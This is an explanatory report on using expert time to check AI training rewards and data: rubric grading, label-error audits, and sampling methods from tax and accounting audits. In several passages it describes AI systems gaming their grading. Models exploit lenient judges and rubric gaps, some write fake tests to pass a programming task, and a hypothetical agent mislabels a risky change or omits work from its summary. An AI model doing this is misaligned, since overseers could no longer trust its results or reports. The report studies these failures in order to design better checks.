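| Says that a baby under three months needs a doctor at once | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs in older babies | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Advises giving fluids | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | Not met | Met |

An answer's score is usually the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights, with negative scores raised to zero. Answer A scores 9/12, or 0.75, and answer B scores (3 + 2 + 1 − 4)/12, or 0.17. If these two answers form a group in GRPO, the algorithm subtracts their average score, 0.46, from each score. A gets +0.29 and B gets −0.29, so training makes answers like A more likely.

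### How faithfully judges apply the criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations, uses this kind of scoring on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades responses against them.

OpenAI checked the grader against 60,896 physician verdicts. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of the graded responses and got 0.707. Physicians marked 77% of the cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

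Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among the physicians, who gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The test also covered only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

The wording of a criterion affects how well a judge can apply it. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people and models graded long research reports by the same criteria. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied". Adding a short example to each criterion raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three points. When a language model expanded the criteria instead, agreement fell by about 20 points.

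### Rubrics as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, because one expert spending three hours on each would need about 60 years to write all 40,000.

In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave each answer one overall rating. Training on these ratings raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test (both relative gains), compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. It did only slightly better than training on ratings that compared each answer with a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics for each prompt because it missed what particular prompts required.

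Gunjal and colleagues also trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physician-written rubrics already existed, and tested the models on 1,000 others.

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
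| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on reference answers. If an expert can write a good answer faster than a good rubric, it may be best for the expert to write the answer and let a model derive the criteria from it. But HealthBench also grades by rubric, so a model that had only learned to satisfy checklists could score well on it.

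A team can also reuse criteria across similar prompts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained models on general health criteria and reports better performance on separate rubrics that people wrote for individual prompts.

### When a rubric saves time

Three hours per rubric may be too low for difficult work. ResearchRubrics contains 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts and took more than 2,800 hours of human labor, or about 28 hours per prompt. For each prompt, one person drafted the prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. These people, whom Sharma and colleagues call experts, were skilled generalists with a science or engineering background, and specialists would cost more. At 28 hours, a rubric breaks even after 112 answers that take 15 minutes each to grade, or after 14 that take two hours each.

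Even a small training run can produce thousands of answers. In one run reported in *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. It wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes, or about 12,800 in total. Grading them with an automated judge cost about $12, or about a tenth of a cent per answer.

Grading these answers by hand would take 3,200 hours at 15 minutes each. Writing the rubrics would take 960 hours at three hours per prompt. At 28 hours per prompt, it would take about 9,000 hours, and hand grading would be faster. But if each answer took two hours to grade, even the 28-hour rubrics would save about 16,600 hours.

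Experts also need to keep grading some answers to check the rubric. If they grade a share s of the answers by hand, the break-even point rises to H/[t(1 − s)]. Grading 5% by hand raises it only from 12 answers to 13. In the example, that grading would add 160 hours to the 960.

### Rubrics written by models

Without reference answers, models often write poor rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how often seven judges chose the better answer in 1,147 pairs. Accuracy was 39–57% without a rubric, 47–60% when the judge wrote its own, and 73–85% with a human-written one. Every judge was 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human-written rubric than with its own. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

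One prompt asked how much someone would save with "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3%.

A few expert criteria can make a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two human-written criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. An expert who can't spare three hours for a prompt could still write down the two requirements a model is most likely to miss.

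Later results are mixed. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) found that replacing human rubrics with model-written ones sometimes made grading of short student answers less accurate. For one set of biology answers, the human rubric based scores on the number of scientific questions a student had asked, while the model's rubric based them on depth of understanding. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) improved model-written rubrics by trying them on sample answers, then adding overlooked requirements and removing poor criteria. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than scores from the best competing method.

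### Higher scores and worse answers

A model in training can exploit mistakes by the judge or gaps in the rubric. To distinguish the two, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models regrade the answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited early in training, and 65% later on. A common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a better training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

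Using the better judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics, though. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria was part of the problem. About 90% of the weight in these model-written rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, which are harder to list in full than what a good answer contains. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench also favor inclusion, at 76% and 22.5%.

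Adding up the criteria also means that easy points can make up for a missing essential. In the fever example, an answer that says only that young babies should see a doctor scores 6/12, the same as an answer that leaves this out but covers warning signs, temperature and fluids.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters by editing an untrained model's answers. Deleting the key advice lowered the average reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without explaining it added 7.3. Training then shifted the model's answers in the same direction. The table shows the model's scores on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations and on separate physician criteria that check whether an answer gets the main decision right.

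| Model | Criteria for the conversation | Main decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the bottom row, an answer earned credit for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them and avoided a stated serious failure. If the first two fever criteria form one group and the next two another, the answer that never mentions young babies drops from 0.5 to 0.25, while answer A stays at 0.75 (leaving out the aspirin criterion). Grouping recovered part of the loss, but the model still made worse decisions than it had before training.

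A language model did all of this grading. The damage varied by field. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs and another did in 94%, but both almost always preferred the trained model for creative and other writing.

### What experts don't write down

Experts can't anticipate every error when they write a rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a hundredfold overdose, into otherwise unchanged medical answers. Clinicians reviewed 117 examples, and in about 80% of their verdicts they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But the original and altered answers often got the same score under the rubrics of three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench.

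Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact in question. In a separate test with difficult errors, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for particular types of error helped, but someone has to know those types in advance, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers. Checking claims against outside sources caught some errors that the rubrics missed.

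Other knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that experts use it without being able to state it fully. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics to judge sections of research papers. The first model-written rubrics listed content to cover, and gave model-written text higher scores than the experts' writing. The researchers then had a model revise its instructions for writing rubrics, using cases where the rubrics had misjudged expert prose. By the fourth round, the experts' writing scored higher, and the rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection, although nobody had asked for these qualities at the start.

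Examples may therefore convey things that instructions don't. Consistent with this, Ye and Benton found that fine-tuning their proxies on expert critiques and scores worked much better than giving them a written grading guide.

### Checking a rubric with occasional expert grades

Experts need to check the judge and the rubric separately. They can check the judge by marking individual criteria on a random sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. They should grade whole answers without looking at the rubric to find gaps in it.

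*Rubric Dropout* automates the first check by having a stronger model regrade answers every 20 training steps and tracking the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger model rejects. This can reveal a lenient judge, but a stronger model that uses the same rubric will also miss anything the rubric omits.

A few expert comparisons can reveal a broad decline. Suppose experts compare the original and trained models' answers to 20 random prompts, without knowing which is which. If they favored the original model as often as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges did, there would be a more than 99% chance that most of the 20 verdicts favored it. Judging the 40 answers would take ten hours at 15 minutes each. A sample this small would probably miss a rare dosing error.

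Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to check. They give the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger models' rubric scores. Measuring it requires no judge, so a team can track it throughout training and call in experts when it levels off. But because the likelihood follows the rubric score, it can keep rising while the model exploits a gap in the rubric. Some expert checks should therefore follow a fixed schedule.

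When experts find a gap in a rubric, they can add a criterion that applies to every later answer. They should then grade a fresh sample, because the new criterion may penalize good answers or give the model something else to exploit.

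## Estimating the error rate of a training dataset

Experts can also check a dataset's existing labels. Reviewing a few hundred is usually enough to estimate how many are wrong, which helps a team decide whether experts should spend their time correcting labels or labeling new data.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit has six steps:

1. Define an error in advance, preferably as yes-or-no questions. For a math problem, it might be a wrong reference answer. For a pair of model outputs, it might be a choice that careful experts would reverse.
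2. Fix the population, which should be the exact set of labels that training will use, after any filtering.
3. Draw a random sample before anyone looks at the items.
4. Have at least two experts judge each item without seeing the existing label or each other's verdicts, because people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them.
5. Record these verdicts, then have the experts discuss the items on which they differ. A third expert settles the rest or marks them as contested.
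6. Report the number of items, the number of errors and a confidence interval.

The audit of *MisleadQA* (2026), a test set of questions with misleading context, followed much of this procedure. The researchers picked 150 of the 959 items with a seeded ranking, so nobody could swap out an awkward item later. Annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each item. They took the source facts as correct, so the audit couldn't catch a wrong fact. They found one flawed item, on which two annotators had initially disagreed. Dividing 1 by 150 gives an error rate of 0.7%, but the flawed item came from a group the researchers had sampled more heavily than the others. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.4%.

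### How many items to check

To measure an error rate of about p to within a margin of d, a team needs roughly

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

items, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02², or about 456 items. At two hours each, one review of every item takes 912 hours. If the experts find 23 errors, the estimate is 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.4% to 7.5% by Wilson's method, which suits low error rates. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many items.

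The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, which matters only when the sample is a large part of it. The number of items needed then falls from n to n/(1 + (n − 1)/N), where N is the number of items in the dataset. The corrected number is about 313 for a dataset of 1,000 items, 436 for 10,000 and 456 for a million.

Reporting separate results for each subject area takes many more audited items, because each area needs its own sample. Measuring the error rate in each of ten areas to within 2 points takes about 4,560 items. Splitting the original 456 among them leaves about 46 each, with a margin of more than 6 points. In *MisleadQA*, two of the groups had only 15 audited items each, out of 200. All 15 passed in both groups, but by the rule of three, each group could still have an error rate of up to about one in five.

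Related items also carry less information than independent ones. *VeRA* (2026) generated new versions of math test problems, and experts who checked 209 of these versions found no errors. Treating the 209 as independent gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But versions of the same problem share a program that computes the answer, so a bug in it could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of versions once raises the bound to 2.0%.

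Mistakes by the experts matter most when label errors are rare. If the experts wrongly reject 2% of the correct labels, a true error rate of 5% looks like 6.9%. The corrections for an imperfect automated judge also work for experts, if the team can estimate how often the experts are wrong.

### Ranking suspicious labels

A random audit measures errors but finds few of them. To find more, a team can rank labels by how suspicious they look and have experts start at the top. *Confident learning* is a common way to do this:

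1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, rotating until every item has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class on items carrying its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item labeled "cheetah" as a probable tiger if its tiger probability reaches the tiger threshold. These counts, after rescaling, estimate how often each class carries each label, and so the total number of errors.
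4. Rank the items by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flag that number of items with the lowest scores.

If the classifier gives an image labeled "cheetah" a 10% chance of being a cheetah and an 80% chance of being a tiger, the score is −0.7, and the image goes near the top of the list.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this method to ten well-known datasets, mostly their test sets. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item they checked, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the given label. Four of the datasets show how much the results varied:

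| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed share of flagged | Confirmed share of dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (photos) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.9% |

The share of flagged items that are wrong differs from the error rate because it depends on how good the ranking is, which is why 20news has the highest share but few errors. The share of the whole dataset found to be wrong is a lower bound on the error rate, because nobody checked the unflagged items. Northcutt and colleagues therefore report an average error rate of "at least" 3.3%.

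To estimate the error rate, a team also has to sample the unflagged labels. Suppose a method flags 5,000 of 100,000 labels. Experts check 200 flagged labels and find 100 errors, then check 300 unflagged labels and find 9. The estimate is 2,500 errors among the flagged labels and 2,850 among the rest, for a rate of 5.4%, give or take 1.9 points. A random sample of 500 would have been almost as precise but would have contained only about 27 errors instead of 109.

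A ranking also misses mistakes that the model shares. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked exam questions that at most one of the tested models had got right, and found two wrong answers in the key of a high school statistics exam. If most of the models had made the same mistakes as the key, those questions would not have been rechecked.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert-written test sets contain errors too. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the official answers contradicted peer-reviewed literature, about 50% had support and about 20% depended on interpretation.

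HLE's question selection probably contributed to its errors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that HLE's makers rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got through this filter. A question with a wrong official answer gets through easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If only 3% of the 70,000 had wrong answers and nearly all of those got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

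An update to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that HLE's makers responded with their own check, which found an error rate of 18%. Much of the dispute was about what counts as an error, since their figure on a health-focused subset rose from 18% to 25% under a different rule for counting dissenting experts, according to the same post.

Later audits also found many problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions chosen for requiring several steps of reasoning. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-audited all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and setting 689 aside as uncertain. Many revisions fixed notation or the worked solution, so the 73% of questions that were revised or set aside did not all have wrong answers. After the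 revisions, models scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the auditors used models' answers as supporting evidence when deciding what to revise.

If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only about 82%. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, HLE's makers have since released HLE-Rolling, which they cleaned up over a year with outside experts, for use once models reach this "noise ceiling". Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original HLE as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions.

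### Errors and expert disagreement

A label is an error if qualified experts reject it after seeing the evidence. If the experts still disagree after discussing it, the label is contested, and replacing it with one expert's opinion doesn't make it more accurate.

The estimated error rate can change a lot depending on how the team counts labels that only one expert rejects. Suppose two experts audit 456 items. Both reject 20 labels, and they split on another 30. Counting only joint rejections gives an error rate of 4.4%, while counting any rejection gives 11.0%. If the experts discuss the 30 split labels and find that 12 are wrong and 10 are right, but can't settle the other 8, the team should report 7.0% errors and 1.8% contested labels.

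Even the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet weren't all clear mistakes. In 1,428 cases, most workers chose the label the classifier suggested. In 597, most thought that both that label and the original one applied, in 293 most thought that neither did, and in 598 there was no majority.

The mix of error and uncertainty also varies by field. Among the HLE questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, 37% of the math answers were wrong and about 4% were uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters were uncertain. Some of the uncertainty reflects limits in the auditors' expertise, so "uncertain" doesn't always mean that specialists would disagree.

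A team can represent contested labels as probabilities and train on those, as Snorkel does when its rules conflict, but should leave contested labels out of training that rewards matching a single correct answer.

### Audits of training sets

Training sets often get less scrutiny than test sets and can have much higher error rates. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) audited a random sample of 600 items from the training set of BIRD, which pairs questions with the database queries that answer them. One author proposed a correction, a second verified it and another settled any conflict. They found errors in 372 items, or 62% (margin of error about 4 percentage points). The second author saw the first one's correction, so their verdicts weren't fully independent, but that is unlikely to explain an error rate this high.

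Zhu and Kang used a separate BIRD test set in which an outside team had corrected 161 of 498 items, or 32%. Using 32% as the training set's error rate would have understated it by half.

Zhu and Kang also audited a math training set that was supposed to contain only wrong answers. Earlier researchers had trained a model on it and concluded that wrong answers do little harm. In a random sample of 20, eight of the "wrong" answers were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checking program didn't recognize an equivalent form. The full cleanup removed 16.4% of the answers. The 95% interval for eight out of 20 runs from about 22% to 61%. Since 16.4% is below that range, either the sample happened to contain unusually many correct answers or the cleanup missed some. A final check of 100 items found no errors by the automated judge used in the cleanup, which makes the first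 explanation more likely.

For preference data, recent evidence comes mostly from relabeling. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model disagreed with 25% of the human choices in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and with 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. These percentages measure disagreement and may differ from the error rates. Reversing the flagged choices produced better models than keeping them, which suggests that more than half of the flagged labels were wrong. But the reversal also made the labels more consistent, which alone might make them easier to learn from. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabeled HH-RLHF with automatically chosen safety rules, and in safety tests its reward models mostly beat those trained on the original human labels.

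*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks preference data as it is created. People label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models label a larger "silver" set. A reward model is trained on the silver labels and tested on the gold ones, and the next round of labeling concentrates on examples similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence.

### How much label errors harm training

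Random errors may only slow training down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker, and summarizes the checker's quality as

J = (share of correct outputs accepted) − (share of wrong outputs accepted).

A checker that accepts 70% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, the difference between the two rates. Noise mainly lengthens training as long as J is positive, but wrong outputs come to dominate if J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary at J = 0.

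A wrong reference answer is more harmful than this suggests, because it produces the same wrong reward every time. The checker rejects every correct attempt at the problem and accepts attempts that repeat the mistake, so J is negative for that problem even if it is high on average across the dataset.

In Zhu and Kang's math experiments, replacing 10% of the answers with a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8%. The damage was hard to see during training because the average reward was 149% higher with all the answers wrong than with correct ones, since the model already tended to make those mistakes. Replacing every answer with a random number did more harm, leaving the model less accurate than before training.

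Natural errors had a similar effect. Five models trained on the original 600 BIRD items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected items.

Five improved training methods didn't make up for the errors when half of the math answers were wrong. They fell 3.1% to 7.3% short of ordinary training on correct answers. One of the five adjusts rewards for a known error rate, and it fell short even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. A team can therefore learn from an audit how serious its problem is, but putting the measured rate into a correction formula may not solve it.

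### When to relabel, filter or accept

Finding each wrong label takes more expert time when errors are rare. If 5% of labels are wrong and each check takes two hours, experts checking at random spend an average of 40 hours per error found. If they check a flagged list where half of the labels are wrong, they spend an average of four hours per error.

In the earlier example with 5,000 flagged labels, relabeling all of them would take 10,000 hours and lower the error rate from 5.4% to 2.9%. Deleting them would take no additional expert time and lower it to 3.0%, but would also remove about 2,500 correct labels. If the correct labels are easy to replace, the team should delete the flagged ones. But flagged items are often unusual or difficult, so deleting them may remove the cases the model most needs to learn.

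Repair is more attractive when items are expensive to create. In *VeRA*, 566 of 2,299 harder problems failed their first expert audit, and 454 of those passed after repair. Repair is also more useful when many errors have the same cause, because an expert can correct hundreds of labels at once by fixing one faulty answer program or labeling rule.

Accepting the errors makes sense when they are few, scattered and hard to find. But Zhu and Kang found no error rate low enough to be harmless, so a team still has to compare the performance lost to the errors with what experts could gain by spending the same hours elsewhere. It can measure that loss as they did, by correcting a few hundred random training items, training one model on the corrected version and one on the original, and comparing the two on a test set that experts have verified.

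## Audit sampling in tax, accounting and manufacturing

Tax agencies, accountants and factories rationed expert checks long before AI developers did. Some of their methods can be applied to training data almost unchanged, but others depend on facts about taxpayers, invoices or machine parts that aren't true of a model's outputs.

### Risk-scored and random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Most are operational audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax and concentrate on returns with a high risk score. The much smaller National Research Program audits a stratified random sample, checking each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also fits its main risk score only to these random audits. Operational audits would be a poor basis for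 the score because they mainly cover returns that the previous score already rated as risky. An AI team that trains a classifier to flag outputs for expert review has the same reason to keep a random sample.

Random audits are easy to cut when money is short. *Tax Gap* (2024), by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, shows that the sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021. Estimates for small groups are affected most. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners and now includes fewer than 500, which more than doubles the standard error for that group.

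The IRS now uses models to score every return before selecting which to audit, aiming to get more from fewer audits. It draws 1,500 returns from the whole population, grouped by how much each could reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of misreporting. It selects another 2,500 that are likely to yield a large tax change. GAO criticized the IRS for dropping the old method before evaluating the new one.

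Even thorough audits miss a lot. For 2014–2016, examiners found individual underreporting worth $145 billion a year. The IRS raised this to $278 billion by estimating what its best examiner would have found, but that adjustment can't include what every examiner misses. In a pilot on very high-income returns, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally spotted different potential problems than the usual examiners did.

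The IRS can't check this by auditing the same taxpayer twice, but an AI team can give the same outputs to two experts. If each expert finds 20 errors and 10 of them are the same, each has found half of the other's errors, which suggests about 40 errors in total. (This assumes that the two experts' misses are independent. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, the true number is higher.)

### One set of audits for two purposes

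Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could both find unpaid tax and measure it. They treated this as a bandit problem with an extra requirement: after each round, the learner must also estimate the average unpaid tax across all returns, including those it didn't audit. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, has four steps:

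1. A model predicts the unpaid tax on each return.
2. A formula turns the predictions into weights. One setting controls how strongly the weights favor high predictions.
3. The method groups returns with similar weights, picks a group with probability proportional to its average weight, and picks a return at random within the group.
4. The estimate uses the same 1/p weighting as spot-checks.

Suppose a team applies this to 900 outputs with an average weight of 0.1 and 100 outputs with an average weight of 0.9. Of 50 reviews, about 5 go to the large group and 45 to the small one. Each review in the large group then represents 180 outputs, so one error there changes the estimate a lot.

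Henderson and colleagues tested the method on real random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year the learner could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year later.

| How the learner chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
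| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, less noise | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The four targeted methods found similar amounts, given the uncertainty in the results, and each found more than three times as much as random selection. Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates were noisy. Its typical error from bias and noise combined was about 25% in the better setting, compared with about 10% for the method in the third row, which used a model to estimate the average.

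According to Henderson and colleagues, many public uses require estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. The choice is less clear for an AI team with a few hundred reviews, because a biased estimate may well be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. But more reviews don't necessarily remove the bias, and the team can't tell how large it is without a random sample.

### The deterrence condition

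Audits can also discourage people from cheating in the first place. Suppose a taxpayer could avoid a tax of T by hiding some income. With probability p, an audit uncovers this, and the taxpayer has to pay the tax plus a fine of F times T. The expected gain from hiding the income is

(1 − p)T − pFT,

which is negative only if

p > 1/(1 + F).

At F = 0.75, the US penalty for civil tax fraud, audits would have to catch at least 57% of evaders. The actual audit rate is far lower. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026) puts it at 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, and at 7.9% for people reporting $10 million or more. At a 0.36% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be about 277 times the unpaid tax. The rate may fall further, since the IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal 2025 than the year before, according to Taxgirl (2026), a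 tax news site. Yet Americans pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time.

The main reason is that the IRS has other ways to catch false returns. Employers, banks and other third parties report what they pay people, and IRS computers compare these reports with tax returns. In fiscal 2025 the IRS received 4.5 billion reports and closed 987,460 cases from this matching program, about twice as many as the 497,621 audits it closed. Someone who leaves out a salary that an employer has reported is very likely to get caught, whatever the audit rate.

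Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the effect of third-party reports in Denmark. They selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The researchers found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported, but on 37% of the income that only they reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 2%. In the United States, people similarly misreport about 1% of income when there is substantial third-party reporting and about 55% when there is little or none.

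The simple condition still predicts too much evasion. Danish taxpayers declared most of their income even when no third party reported it. Some people are honest, some dislike the risk, and hiding more income may itself make an audit more likely. People also reported more income when Kleven and colleagues sent them letters warning of a possible audit, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability.

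In AI training, the closest equivalent of a third-party report is a record that the policy can't alter. If a coding agent reports that its change passes every test, a program can rerun the original tests on a clean copy. In Li and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, the models could pass by writing their own fake tests, which is like letting taxpayers fill in their employers' reports. If programs check the claims that independent records can confirm, experts can spend their time on the rest, such as whether a treatment plan suits the patient.

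### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

An accountant checking what customers owe a company may find thousands of small invoices and a few huge ones. If the aim is to learn whether the total is badly overstated, a random sample of invoices wastes most of the effort on small sums. *Monetary-unit sampling* instead gives every dollar the same chance of being selected. The accountant lists the invoices, picks dollars at fixed intervals from a random starting point, and checks the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar.

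The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* credits Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, and Frederick Stephan of Princeton with what is apparently the first version of a method for setting an upper bound on the error in audited accounts. Stringer presented it in 1963. Audit samples often contain no errors, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. The new method still gave a sensible upper bound in those cases.

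The five items below come from the National Academies report. The last column shows each item's chance of selection if the accountant picks two dollars, $1,000 apart.

| Recorded value | Overstated by | Share of value that is wrong | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | $30 | 10% | 30% |
| $800 | $40 | 5% | 80% |
| $600 | $60 | 10% | 60% |
| $200 | $50 | 25% | 20% |
| $100 | $100 | 100% | 10% |

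To estimate the total error, the accountant averages the share of each selected item that is wrong and multiplies that average by the total value of $2,000. If the two dollars fall in the $300 and $600 items, the estimate is 10% of $2,000, or $200. Across all possible starting points, the estimates range from $150 to $1,050 and average $280, which is the true error.

If the sample contains no errors, the rule of three applies to dollars. To rule out an overstatement of more than M in an account worth Y, the accountant needs about 3Y/M selections. For a $10 million account and a limit of $500,000, that is 60 selections, regardless of the number of invoices. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US sampling standard for audits of public companies, auditors should individually examine items whose errors alone could exceed the limit. Monetary-unit sampling does this automatically, because an invoice larger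 than the gap between selected dollars is always selected.

An AI team can replace dollars with the estimated damage an output could do. This amounts to importance sampling that assumes every output is equally likely to fail, so it suits teams that can estimate potential damage but not failure rates.

The *Financial Audit Manual* from GAO (2026) recommends the method mainly for detecting overstatements, and only where no item can be wrong by more than its recorded value. AI outputs can easily violate that condition, so the limitation matters more for AI than for accounting. If an agent labels a code change as a typo fix, the team may estimate its stakes at near zero and almost never select it for review, even though the change opens a security hole.

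Auditors look for understated items by sampling from a source other than the records being tested. The PCAOB points out that sampling recorded sales can't reveal an unrecorded sale, so an auditor might sample shipping documents instead. Similarly, a team that wants to know what an agent left out of its work summary should sample from the system's log of commands and file changes.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

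Factories often judge a whole delivery of parts from a small sample, a practice called *acceptance sampling*. A plan might be to inspect 50 parts and accept the batch if at most one is defective. If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of acceptance is

(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹.

| Defective share of the batch | Chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
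| 10% | 3% |

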